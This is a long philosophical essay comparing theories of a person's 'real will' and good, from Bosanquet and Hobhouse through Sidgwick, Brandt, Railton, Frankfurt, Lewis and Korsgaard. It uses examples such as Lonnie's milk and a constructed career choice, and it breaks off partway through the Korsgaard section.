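The liberal sociologist L. T. Hobhouse (1918), in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State*, denied that my "real will" is really my will. He starts from Bosanquet's admission that I might not recognise my real will if somebody showed it to me. In that case, Hobhouse argues, it may be something I never actually will. He agrees that people often choose things that disappoint them, but he thinks a man who chooses badly has still chosen, and that his mistake is as much a fact about his will as the restlessness that led him to it.

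Bosanquet seems to assume that a person wills whatever his present will implies. Hobhouse calls this quite fallacious. If you show me a consequence of my decision that I hadn't foreseen, I may recoil and decide against it. Suppose a man votes for lower local taxes and then learns that the library will have to close. He may well change his mind because he now knows more. We wouldn't say that he had willed the closure all along, and we needn't say that he had really willed the higher taxes.

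Hobhouse then imagines an ordinary man, John Jones, being shown the harmonious life he would lead as a rational being. Jones sees no room in it for his passions, his physical appetites or his desire to get the better of other people, all of which seem very real to him. When he hears that they contradict one another, he answers, "Consistency be hanged! I will have my life in parts". Argument alone won't move him; one would have to change his emotions and his will. Hobhouse thinks this concedes the point, since Jones would have to become a different man. People can reform, but that doesn't mean the reformed will was already there.

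Hobhouse also objects to the word "real". A passing mood is as real as a settled one while it lasts. We can sensibly distinguish what is permanent in a person from what is passing, but the permanent part is not harmonious, because people's deepest attachments also conflict. A man may feel, without illusion, that a love affair goes to the foundation of his being, and it may still conflict with his public duties or his obligations to his family. If his real self is whatever goes deep in him, it contains worse conflicts than those between a lasting interest and a whim.

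This last argument seems to me the strongest. Bosanquet can reply that his test is which life gives effect to the self as a whole, not depth. He doesn't side with reason against desire, and he allows that we may call ourselves free when love conquers reason. But the man with the love affair can't give effect to his whole self, because whatever he decides, he will lose something about as central to him as what he keeps.

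Bosanquet has better answers to Jones. He cites the psychologist William James, who noticed that drunkards and cowards never talk about overcoming their sobriety or conquering their courage. People apparently take sides among their own motives, and they tend to take the same side. Jones is unusual in taking no side, but he also says he wants each part of his life to be as good as he can make it, and the parts affect one another. If he loses his drinking companions because he habitually gets the better of people, he has a reason to change the habit even if he cares nothing for consistency. However, this gives him no reason to remove conflicts that never spoil anything for him.

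Hobhouse's contrast between revealing a will and transforming it is also too sharp. A woman who takes up pottery at sixty may say she had needed something like it for years. She has changed, because she had no particular wish to make pots before, but if pottery relieves a dissatisfaction she used to feel, she may also have discovered something. We can't rely only on what she says afterwards, since a man who has joined a cult may say much the same. It helps to know whether she was dissatisfied beforehand and whether the change relieved that dissatisfaction. Many of the changes Bosanquet has in mind would pass this test, but turning Jones into a perfectly harmonious being probably wouldn't, because he wasn't dissatisfied with his lack of harmony.

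### The man who wants a car

The American philosopher Brand Blanshard came to accept the theory by reading attacks on it. In *Reason and Politics* (1961), a chapter of his book *Reason and Goodness*, he recalls expecting some amusement from the critics. Halfway through Hobhouse, he had begun to think the case for the theory was impregnable. He admits that Bosanquet stated it more obscurely than he needed to, and in places seemed to endorse absolutism and nationalism. Blanshard prefers to speak of a rational will, whose object is whatever a person would judge on reflection to be the greatest good.

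Blanshard imagines a man who goes to a dealer to buy a car. The man's actual will is to have the car. But suppose somebody convinces him that it won't help his business, that his son and daughter will probably have accidents in it, and that if he buys it he can't afford the larger house his family badly needs. He may well decide not to buy it. He may not have been thinking about any of this at the dealer's, but it changes his mind as soon as he sees how it bears on the purchase. Blanshard infers that the man wanted the car subject to tacit conditions, which we can discover by finding out what would dissuade him.

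This improves on Bosanquet's account. It explains how a person can have a will he isn't aware of, and it suggests a way of discovering it. It also answers the case of the library. If the voter stops supporting lower taxes when he hears about the closure, that is evidence that he already cared about the library, even though he hadn't willed any particular level of tax.

Blanshard goes further and argues that the man's concern for his family is also open to correction, perhaps by his duties to his profession or his country, and those in turn by something else. Ultimately, his rational will aims at the best outcome that ideally competent reflection could identify. An objector says this is absurd because it means that everybody already wills whatever he ought to will. Blanshard answers, "out with the word 'will'". He agrees that this isn't a will in the ordinary sense and that the man doesn't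 know its object in detail. It is an ideal the man commits himself to whenever he puts off a pleasure for something better, or admits the force of another person's claim when he would prefer not to.

That answer gives Hobhouse much of what he asked for, since he wanted to call the corrected will ideal rather than real. He also grants that something real in each of us corresponds to the idea of a harmonious life. The remaining dispute is over how much a person commits himself to by ordinary good sense. Someone who gives up a car to house his family shows that he cares about them, but hardly that he accepts every conclusion perfect reflection would reach about the greatest good, including some that might horrify him.

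Blanshard also holds that the rational will has the same object in everyone. He argues that people couldn't reason with one another about what to do unless they shared an end. He even applies this to the Russians and Americans at the United Nations, who in his view disagreed about means but both wanted knowledge, freedom and happiness for most people. But two people can reason together if they share some ends, without sharing an ultimate one. A couple who both want a quiet holiday can reason about where to go even if one is religious and the other isn't.

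### From what people really will to what others may force on them

Bosanquet identifies the real will with the state, or at least thinks the state partly embodies it. Here, as in the later lecture, he means much more by the state than the government, but he also says that the state necessarily uses force. Much of this force is benign. We don't want to neglect sanitation or our duties as trustees, but we are too ignorant or lazy to see to them unless the law instructs and reminds us. Bosanquet calls the state "the fly-wheel of our life" because it carries us along when our own efforts flag.

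Elsewhere he sounds more alarming. He says that we may treat a person's average nature as a means to his truer or fuller self, and that the average nature "has no rights against it". A government might use this view to justify imprisoning a man for defying it, by claiming that the punishment serves his truer self.

Hobhouse saw a danger in the term "real will". If a certain kind of life expresses a man's real will, then people who force him to lead it can claim that they aren't interfering with his will. They only have to suppose that he can't judge for himself, and in principle this leaves no limit to what they may do to him. Yet by Bosanquet's own account nobody knows what the real will is, because working it out is so roundabout that its owner wouldn't recognise the result. Hobhouse thinks that the law may sometimes be justified in stopping a man from drinking or in making him join the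 army, but that to say his will is free in the very thing he most resents is to mock him.

Bosanquet had argued that force is objectionable because it is hostile to the growth of a mind, not because it comes from other people, and that a person can do this kind of violence to himself. Hobhouse replies that nobody can use force on himself in the sense that others can use it on him. A drinker who stops because of tomorrow's headache is anticipating an effect of the drink, not threatening himself. A man who threatens another with a penalty attaches it to the act from outside and feels neither the craving nor the punishment, which is why rulers can so easily be careless with penalties. Hobhouse adds that being like other people, or agreeing with them, doesn't make anyone part of a single self with them.

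Forty years later, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made a related charge in his inaugural lecture at Oxford, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958). He distinguished negative freedom, which depends on the options open to a person, from positive freedom, which is being master of one's own life. The idea of positive freedom, though it sounds harmless, invites us to divide a person into a higher self that ought to be in charge and a lower self that needs discipline. Someone may then identify the higher self with a nation, a class or a state, and bully actual people in the name of their real selves. Berlin accepted that it can be justifiable to coerce people for the sake of something they would pursue if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion because they have willed it without knowing.

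He was therefore asking people to keep apart three claims, such as these about a man called Tom:

1. Giving up drink would be good for Tom.
2. Tom really wills to give up drink.
3. Other people may force Tom to give up drink.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, unless we decide that people really will whatever is good for them, in which case the second adds nothing to the first. The second doesn't imply the third either. A man may sincerely want a tidy flat, but that doesn't entitle his neighbour to break in and tidy it. Other people may also be justified in using force when neither of the first two claims is true. The police can stop a drunk man from driving to protect everyone else on the road, whatever he wills and whether or not the drive would have harmed him.

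Still, what people really want sometimes affects whether others may use force. Mill imagined someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill says an official may pull him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. This is plausible because the man would agree as soon as he understood. That reason doesn't apply to a will he wouldn't recognise even after a full explanation.

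Blanshard's defence of the theory against the charge of tyranny depends on cases like Mill's. The political theorist Harold Laski had mentioned the Nonconformists, Protestants outside the Church of England, who objected to paying an education tax under an Act of 1902. He said that a Nonconformist who paid it did so because he thought it better to put up with one bad law than to challenge the authority behind all laws. Blanshard says that this concedes everything he needs. The man dislikes the law but wants more to keep the government that made it, and we may as well call what he wants most his real will. Similarly, a careless driver may curse the policeman who fines him but privately approve of him.

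In both cases the person can recognise the preference as his own. Laski also mentioned a revolutionary in prison for trying to overthrow the government. The revolutionary doesn't want to keep the government, so Blanshard can't say of him what he says of the taxpayer. Blanshard would have to appeal to what the revolutionary would want after ideal reflection, and the revolutionary may deny that he would want it. The real will therefore seems least able to justify force where a government would most like to appeal to it. Blanshard concedes that it is "repellent and dangerous" for people in authority to override someone's own view of his good. He rightly points out that every government has to overrule somebody, but a government can do that without telling people that they agree.

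### Bosanquet's limits on the state

Bosanquet did think force should have limits, and he devoted a chapter to them. He argues that the state can make people act in certain ways, and even intend to, but can't make them act from the motives that would give their actions value. A man who supports his parents only because he fears a fine has done something useful, but the act is no longer part of the best life for him. So whenever the state compels people, it leaves less room for good action. Bosanquet calls the promotion of morality by force "an absolute self-contradiction". He repeats an exchange in which one man says that compulsory religion is surely better than no religion, and another replies that he can't see the difference.

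Bosanquet concludes that the state should only "hinder hindrances" to the best life, a principle he takes from Kant. It may compel education to hinder illiteracy, but it may not punish people for immorality as such. For harder cases between these, he suggests that anyone who proposes compulsion should be able to point to a definite capacity or tendency to growth, and to a known obstacle that frustrates it. Removing the obstacle should also be a small matter compared with what it sets free. His example is a proposal to fund training for boys who wanted to go to sea, which was supported by evidence that many boys and their parents were eager for it and that only the lack of training held them back.

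He borrows another rule from Green, that we should enforce an act only if it is better for people to do it, whatever their motive, than not to do it. This rule explains fairly well why the law makes people pay their debts but doesn't make them visit their friends in hospital.

Hobhouse thought Bosanquet was right about the effect of compulsion on motives, as far as it went. The limits also show that Bosanquet didn't directly infer what others may force on people from what those people really will. He himself noticed that the limits seem to clash with his talk of forcing people to be free. He explained that most people willingly accept most of the law, and that the state acts as a force only on what is rebellious, lazy or ignorant in them. He even allowed that rebellion can be a duty when a particular system isn't what it claims to be.

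Some recent scholars have therefore read Bosanquet more sympathetically. Sweet, in *Law and Liberty in J.S. Mill and Bernard Bosanquet*, argues that he could consistently reject parts of liberal individualism and keep others. Panagakou reads his theory as an exploration of the idea of the state as such, and on that reading his praise of the state need not be praise of any particular government. Grygieńć, in *Bernard Bosanquet a Leonard Hobhouse*, emphasises what Bosanquet and his opponent Hobhouse had in common. Both took Green as a model and worked to improve the condition of the poorest. It would be unfair to treat Bosanquet as an apologist for dictatorship.

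But his limits are weaker than they look. He admits that a principle of this kind leaves immeasurable room for sophistry, and that applying it depends almost entirely on good faith. Hobhouse was worried about rulers who are indifferent to the people they coerce, and an appeal to good faith won't restrain such rulers much. Citizens need protection that still works when the government is not especially scrupulous. Hobhouse looked for it in laws that restrict compulsion and in each person's right to have his view heard, even if the decision goes against him.

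The limits also protect the wrong thing. Bosanquet says that moving a family from a bad house to a good one will improve their lives only if a better life was already struggling to express itself and the bad house held it down. This may be a useful warning to reformers who think new buildings solve everything. But a dry bedroom is good for a child with a bad chest even if no such struggle was under way. And if the family would rather stay where they are, Bosanquet's principle requires an official to consider what the move would do for their character, but not to give their refusal any weight in itself.

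## Correcting desires by information and imagination

The family who would rather stay in the damp house may be misjudging the new one. They may think its rent is higher when it is lower, or know that the child's cough would clear up there but be unable to picture a winter without the cough. Bosanquet corrected wants mainly by comparing them with other wants. Philosophers in a different tradition correct them with facts and imagination, and hold that a person's own response to the facts settles what is good for them.

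### Sidgwick's perfect forecast

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. One objection is that people often want things they know are bad for them. A man may want champagne that is sure to disagree with him, or revenge when he knows he would do better to make peace. Sidgwick answers that, when the after-effects come, the man will dislike them more than he now desires the drink. He foresees them, but they are not yet "fore-felt", so the thought of them does too little to change what he wants. He has all the facts he needs about the headache but does not imagine it vividly enough.

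Sidgwick then sets the after-effects aside and considers the champagne itself. People often find that a thing is less good than they expected, and sometimes they suspect this while they pursue it. So what someone desires is only an apparent good. The strength of a desire is also a poor measure of how good its object is. A prudent man tries to curb his desire for fine weather or great wealth, because he can't get them by his own effort, but he still judges them to be just as good.

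These points lead to a first definition. A thing is desirable to the degree that someone would desire it if they thought they could get it by their own action, and if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like.

By this definition the champagne may still be desirable, since it may taste exactly as good as the man expects. To define his good on the whole, Sidgwick has to include the consequences. He considers defining it as whatever the man would seek if he could foresee and fully imagine all the consequences of seeking it. But some conduct changes what people want. A man might sink into a lazy life, lose all wish for anything better, and die without regret after living like "a contented pig". Sidgwick doesn't accept the lack of regret as proof that the man chose well. He therefore proposes that the man's good on the whole is whatever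 he would want and pursue now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him.

The man must now compare the lazy life with the other lives he could lead, before the lazy life has altered his tastes. This gives the right answer for a young man who hasn't yet begun to decline. It is less helpful for someone who has been declining for ten years, because his decline has already shaped the desires he would judge by, and he might foresee everything and be happy to carry on.

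### Sidgwick's reservation

Sidgwick finds it somewhat paradoxical to say that people mean anything so elaborate by a man's good on the whole, but he calls the definition intelligible and admissible. It refers only to facts, including facts about what someone would want in circumstances that may never arise, and it needs no further judgement of value or "dictate of Reason".

But Sidgwick thinks this leaves out the authority of a person's calm desire for their good on the whole. He finds it closer to common sense to recognise that authority, as the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler did. If the desire has authority, reason tells the person to follow it when another desire conflicts with it. Sidgwick therefore prefers to say that a person's ultimate good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason and they had only their own existence to consider.

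The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a man of thirty knows that he will have a terrible toothache at forty unless he sees a dentist now. He imagines the pain perfectly and still doesn't mind, because it is ten years away. On the first definition, seeing the dentist doesn't seem to be part of his good. But Sidgwick also says that rational conduct involves an equal regard for all the moments of one's experience. The man's desires are therefore out of harmony with reason, and on the second definition he should go. One could reply that nobody who truly imagined the pain would be indifferent to it, but this psychological claim may be false of some people.

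In the third footnote to *Individuality as the Logical Criterion of Value*, Bosanquet cites the page of Sidgwick's sixth edition where the first definition appears. He writes that this definition seems to make the ultimate good open to argument, though Sidgwick tended to leave it to intuition. He adds that Sidgwick requires the common end to "systematise human activities".

Bosanquet is right that, on this definition, people can argue about what is good for a man. But someone who holds the doctrine could agree that argument may bring out the consequences of drinking champagne, and still maintain that once the man has foreseen and imagined everything, he either wants it or he doesn't. Bosanquet's note also doesn't mention that Sidgwick preferred a different definition. The requirement to systematise activities helps Bosanquet more, because it concerns how the things people care about fit together,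 which a perfect forecast might not change.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt developed the idea of correction by facts into something like a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, though it doesn't require a therapist. A person starts with their current desires and aversions and repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. As Loeb (1995) explains, Brandt counts a desire as rational if and only if it would survive this process, which is roughly "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". On this account, a person's good is the satisfaction of their rational desires.

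Velleman (1988) points out that Brandt restricted the process to available and relevant information, and defined both terms, so it doesn't require omniscience. Brandt also distinguished objectively rational desires, which take account of all the relevant information available, from subjectively rational ones, which take account of what the person's own evidence supports. Heathwood's man with the cherry allergy may therefore have a subjectively rational desire for the pie, if he has no reason to suspect the allergy.

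*Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the process as an attempt to modify idiosyncratic associations from childhood. A child may link two things merely because they occurred together, or may extend a reaction from one thing to everything that resembles it. For example, a woman might dislike all dogs because a terrier bit her when she was four. Whenever she visits her sister, she reminds herself that her sister's old spaniel has never bitten anyone. Her dislike is irrational if it fades after enough visits, but rational, despite its origin, if it would survive every such fact, however often and vividly she thought about it.

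Brandt wanted the process of correcting desires to be free of value judgements, so whether a desire is rational depends on what happens to it in that process. A dislike of spaniels can be assessed without deciding whether spaniels deserve to be disliked. Bosanquet's standard of comprehensiveness and consistency, by contrast, specifies what people should look for in the objects they care about. A Brandtian can call a passion for jigsaw puzzles rational without showing that it engages enough of the person.

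*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt's test distinguishes healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The objection is persuasive for stubborn fears. A man may know everything about house spiders, remind himself of it for years and still run out of the room when he sees one. Brandt has to call his aversion rational, but the man might call it a nuisance and wish he could get rid of it.

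One might also worry that enough repetition would wear down almost any desire, including harmless ones. Brandt replied that he had defined the process to "keep some touch with reality", and that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, which contains the chapter on Brandt, rejects this reply because what would actually diminish a desire is just as hypothetical as what could conceivably diminish it. This objection seems too quick. A sugar lump that never leaves its packet would dissolve in tea and a pebble would not, although one can conceive of a pebble that did. What repeated exposure would do to someone's fear of spiders is likewise a fact about that person, even if it is hard to discover.

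### Railton's ideal advisor

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) compares being attracted to a thing with finding it sweet. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, the person, and the circumstances in which they taste it. Similarly, facts about a person, an object and their surroundings explain why the person wants the object. Railton calls these facts the reduction basis of the want. But he doesn't think wanting something is enough to make it good for someone, because wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought. He proposes a remedy in four steps.

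1. Take an actual person, A, with his own body, tastes, history and circumstances.
2. Give him complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill in choosing means to his ends. Call the result A+.
3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, were he to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.
4. The facts about A that would lead A+ to his answer give A an objective interest. A thing is good for A, in a sense that has nothing to do with morality, if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

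A+'s answers also form a ranking, so A's actual wants can be closer to or further from what is best for him. If A+ finds several options equally appealing, they are equally good for A.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that milk is hard to digest and would make Lonnie worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness. And he knows exactly how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus might well want Lonnie to want the clear fluids.

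Railton uses this idea to explain what happens to people as well as to define what is good for them. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Tad recovers because his wants match his interests better than Lonnie's do. Whether either man believes his wants match his interests makes no difference, since Lonnie could be convinced he needs milk and still feel terrible after drinking it.

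Lonnie comes to want the right drinks more or less by accident. He gives in and drinks the milk, feels worse, and then notices a sign for 7-Up in a shop window. He buys a lukewarm bottle because it reminds him of home, drinks several more, and feels much better the next morning. After a few such trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why they help. Railton thinks people must often adjust their wants in this way, because creatures whose wants never came to fit their needs would not have survived long.

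Railton draws some modest predictions from this. People should usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do and should improve with experience. They should also agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike, such as in their basic motives. But he admits that the process is unreliable. Someone can live a normal life without recognising some of his most fundamental interests, and a culture can teach its members to want things that are bad for them. Lonnie can also learn quickly, because milk makes him ill within hours and he can try something else the same afternoon. It is harder to learn from careers or marriages, because most people try only a few and never see how the others would have turned out.

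The example also complicates the contrast between Bosanquet and later writers. Railton says that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and that these facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. He compares this with radioactive decay. If a perfectly informed physicist would give odds of one in five that a sample of uranium decays at a certain rate, that is because the laws of physics make the probability one in five. The physicist's opinion doesn't make it so, and likewise the wants of Lonnie-Plus don't make the fluids good for Lonnie. On this point Railton sounds rather like Bosanquet, for whom reflection discovers a person's good.

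But the comparison is limited, because a believer in physical probabilities can say what they are without mentioning anybody's opinion. Railton picks out which facts about Lonnie amount to an interest by asking what Lonnie-Plus would want, and has no independent way to do so. Lonnie's dehydration is just a fact about his chemistry unless someone would care whether he recovers. Bosanquet thinks reflection discovers an object complete and coherent enough to satisfy a mind, but Railton has nothing of that kind to appeal to if Lonnie-Plus turns out not to care.

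Railton accepts a consequence that Bosanquet tried hard to avoid, which is that some people's makeup may be such that they need cruel or philistine things to flourish. He would rather say that such things are morally bad, or have no aesthetic value, than insist that they could never be good for anyone. So he can say that the cheerful swindler's frauds may be good for the swindler but are still wrong. This will disappoint anyone who hoped to show that the swindler is missing out, but it lets Railton condemn the frauds without having to find a hidden flaw in the swindler's happiness.

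### Two formulas

Railton's account differs by only a few words from a simpler one that also appeals to an informed version of the person:

1. X is good for A if informed A would want X.
2. X is good for A if informed A would want A to want X.

In the first formula, informed A wants X for himself, in his informed condition. This gives the wrong answer whenever becoming informed changes what a person needs. Suppose a doctor could explain to Lonnie that he is dehydrated. The explanation would help Lonnie a lot, but Lonnie-Plus has no use for it because he already knows. Railton observes that A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, since there is none left to get. The first formula therefore fails to count the explanation as good for Lonnie, while the second counts it because Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie lacks it.

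Becoming informed can also give a person new tastes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving complicated theorems. The informed self may long to work on a difficult problem. We learn very little from this about what would make a good evening for the labourer, who can't read the symbols.

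The second formula also has a problem, because it refers to what A should want rather than what A should have. Sleep would be good for a man with insomnia, but the more he wants it, the longer he lies awake, so his informed self would want him to stop wanting it. If we take the formula literally, it doesn't count sleep as good for him. Railton allows A+ to say what A should seek as well as what A should want, but trying to fall asleep is just as bad for an insomniac as wanting to. It would be better to ask what A+ would want A to have.

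Shemmer also questions how the informed self, A+, is supposed to decide what to want for the actual self, A. He imagines John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish reflects what would suit John, but hardly shows that sweeping is good for the neighbour. If A+ has different goals from A, his wishes for A may be no more reliable. We could require A+ to be benevolent, but being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which is what we are trying to define. Or we could say that A+ wants A to have whatever A+ wants for himself, except what A wouldn't enjoy, such as expensive wine that A can't appreciate. But Shemmer thinks this also relies on ideas about pleasure and well-being that the formula was meant to explain.

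Railton has a better reply to the case of John than Shemmer suggests. He asks what A+ would want to want if he were in A's place himself, rather than asking A+ to wish a neighbour well. People answer questions of this sort all the time. A man who expects to be drunk by midnight, for example, may leave his car keys at home. He is planning for a less sensible version of himself, out of ordinary concern for what will happen to him.

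In another, harder case of Shemmer's, A+ undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. He now thinks it desirable for A to convert as well, and he may sincerely mean this as a wish about what he would do in A's place. But it seems unreasonable for A to convert just because A+ would like him to. Shemmer therefore requires the advice to be reasonable, and adds that someone whom A has good reason to trust must be able, at least in principle, to see the justification for it. This would deal with the conversion, but it introduces a standard of reasonableness that goes beyond information and skill in choosing means. Sidgwick had similarly asked what people would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

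### Three careers

The following example is constructed, and its details don't come from any study. Maya is nineteen and is choosing between three careers. She would most like to be a barrister, then a marine biologist, then a teacher. Her ranking changes as she makes each correction:

| Stage | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | Barrister | Marine biologist | Teacher |
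| After she drops a false belief | Marine biologist | Barrister | Teacher |
| After she foresees the consequences | Barrister | Teacher | Marine biologist |
| After she vividly imagines them | Teacher | Barrister | Marine biologist |

At first, Maya wrongly thinks that criminal barristers are well paid from their first year. Then her cousin, a criminal barrister, shows her what he earned in his first year. She still likes the idea of arguing in court, but without the money it appeals to her less than the sea does.

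Next she works out what would follow from things she already knows. The research jobs she has read about last two years each and are scattered around the world. Her younger brother is disabled and will stay in Leeds, and she wants to see him every week. When she considers these facts together for the first time, marine biology drops to the bottom of her list, while both other careers would let her stay in Leeds. Bosanquet would recognise this step, because Maya corrects one want by comparing it with another.

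In the last step, she imagines an ordinary day in each job, using only facts she already knows. She has always known that a barrister spends many evenings alone with case files and that a teacher spends most of the day with children but, like Sidgwick's champagne drinker, she had foreseen this without feeling it in advance. Now she imagines starting her third box of documents at eleven at night, and then seeing a boy who has been stuck on fractions for a month suddenly understand them. She finds that she minds the late-night paperwork much more than she expected, and that she would love to be there when the boy understands.

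The first correction alone would have left Maya worse off by the standard of her final ranking. With her false belief, she would have become a barrister, which she finally ranks second. If she had corrected only that belief, she would have chosen marine biology, which she finally ranks last. So even if full information would lead Maya to what is good for her, a little more information won't necessarily bring her closer to it. A friend who corrects only one of her mistakes may leave her with a worse choice than if the friend had said nothing.

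Maya's last step is also fragile, because what she imagines may depend on her mood. She may have imagined the boy and his fractions on a cheerful evening, and might have pictured thirty children throwing pens on a gloomy one. Brandt's requirement of repetition helps, since a preference that depends on her mood will probably not survive several attempts. She might also have reached a different ranking if she had made the corrections in a different order. Railton thinks there are fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change after a limited change in their beliefs, and that a long series of such changes might lead to A+. But he says this depends on the order not mattering in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". Some philosophers also doubt that anyone could be fully informed about every life open to them.

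Under the first formula, we ask only which career informed Maya wants. Under the second, we can also ask what she would want for the actual Maya, who is still nineteen and has never taught. Informed Maya already knows what helping in a classroom would be like, so she doesn't need to try it, but she may well want the actual Maya to spend a month doing it before applying for anything.

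## Endorsing one's own desires and making them cohere

Suppose Maya spends her month in a classroom and enjoys it, but still longs to be a barrister, knowing what barristers earn and what their evenings are like. After some thought she realises that she would love to see people look impressed when she tells them what she does. She thinks her longing is vain and wishes she didn't have it. No further fact about the law would help her, because she is judging one of her own desires. Several philosophers have hoped that judgements like hers could correct desires where information can't.

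### Wanting to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to smoke. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. Sider defines a second-order volition in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* as "a wanting that something be your will". Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

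Frankfurt's best-known character is an addict who hates his addiction. Write D(x) for wanting x, and W(x) for acting on the desire for x. The following are true of him:

D(drug), D(abstain) and D(W(abstain)).

Frankfurt's unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When the moment comes, however, he takes the drug. Because he has taken sides, much as William James noticed that drunkards do, he can sensibly say that the force that makes him take it is not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same two desires but doesn't care which of them wins.

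Frankfurt wanted to explain free will and what makes a creature a person, not what is good for anyone. But his idea might be extended into a theory of a person's good. If reflective endorsement, a person's approval of a desire after examining it, shows what that person really wants, perhaps it also shows which desires should count towards their good.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is only another desire, so adding it to a conflict gives none of the desires special authority. Maya's wish to be less vain may come from her grandmother's lectures on modesty, and she may also wish to escape her grandmother's influence. If we side with the highest-order desire, someone can always add a higher one, and if we stop at the second level, we need a reason for stopping there.

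Watson thought people normally ask what is worth doing and seldom start by asking which desires they would like to have. He distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who has just lost badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing any value in doing so. On this view, the addict disowns his craving because he judges that a life without the drug would be better. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to define value by endorsement, because if the addict's endorsement rests on a judgement about what is worth having, it can't also be what makes the thing worth having.

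Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) by comparing endorsement with arithmetic. A man who adds up a column of figures could check his answer forever, but he can reasonably stop once he is confident that more checking would give the same result. Similarly, someone endorses a desire wholeheartedly when they have no reservations about it and expect none to emerge. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt relied instead on satisfaction, meaning no restlessness about one's desires and no inclination to change them. Since satisfaction isn't a further desire, nobody needs a third-order desire to approve of it.

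This deals with the regress, but not with Watson's other point. The column of figures has a correct total, which checking can find, but Frankfurt doesn't say what reflection on a desire could similarly get right. An absence of restlessness can also have bad causes. A woman who gave up painting after twenty years of discouragement may no longer feel any wish to change, but this hardly shows that giving up was good for her. Frankfurt later accepted that a wholehearted person could be thoroughly wicked. Wholeheartedness may well show whether a desire is someone's own, but not whether satisfying it is good for them or for anyone else.

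### What we would want to want

The American philosopher David Lewis combined second-order desires with the kind of vivid imagining that Sidgwick had asked for. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) starts by defining values schematically as exactly those things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

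Lewis argues that valuing isn't simply desiring, and he too uses the example of an addict, who desires his euphoric daze but hates himself for desiring it. To value something, he concludes, is to desire to desire it. He takes the ideal condition to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, so x is a value if and only if we would be disposed, under that condition, to desire to desire x.

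To apply this to prestige, Maya should imagine as thoroughly as she can forty years of impressing strangers, including the pleasure of it. If she then still wishes she didn't care about impressing them, she is not disposed to value prestige. But this shows only what she values, and Lewis's definition concerns what we value. He thought that someone who calls a thing a value makes several claims at once and waits to see which survive. The strongest is that everyone is disposed to value it. If that fails, the speaker may fall back on the claim that most people are, then that the two people in the conversation are, and finally that the speaker is.

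This is an honest description of many arguments about value, but it leaves open what to say when the bold claim fails. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Lewis also worried about how much his theory makes value depend on human psychology. He denied that it quite implies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admitted that it comes "too close for comfort".

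Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that Lewis's theory captures what people ordinarily mean by value. Someone may care a great deal about keeping her surroundings extremely clean and still doubt that this is of great value. Lewis could answer that she doesn't want to want cleanliness, but she can apparently have the same doubt even if she does want to want it and is happy to be that sort of person. Lewis challenged his critics to describe in detail how something could be a value although we weren't disposed to value it, since he couldn't think how. Svavarsdóttir replies that theology can supply the details. For example, a believer might think that God sees great worth in a form of humility that no human being, however imaginative, would ever come to value.

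She therefore suggests that Lewis's theory may work better as a proposal to reform our concept of value than as an analysis of it. She also thinks its defenders should reconsider why people ask whether something has value. If Maya only wanted a fact about her own dispositions, she should welcome an oracle who could tell her the answer. But she may want to go through the thinking and feeling herself, and then the oracle would be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when she has just started a thriller.

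### Korsgaard's test

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), makes this activity of reflection central. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. When I notice a desire, I can step back from it and ask whether it gives me a reason to act.
2. To answer, I need a principle that I could accept as a law for myself.
3. I find such principles in my practical identities, which are descriptions under which I value myself, such as being someone's mother, a doctor or a citizen.
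4. These identities give me reasons only because I am a reflective creature who needs reasons to act. So if I value anything, I have to value my own humanity.
5. Reasons are not private, so I also have to value humanity in other people.

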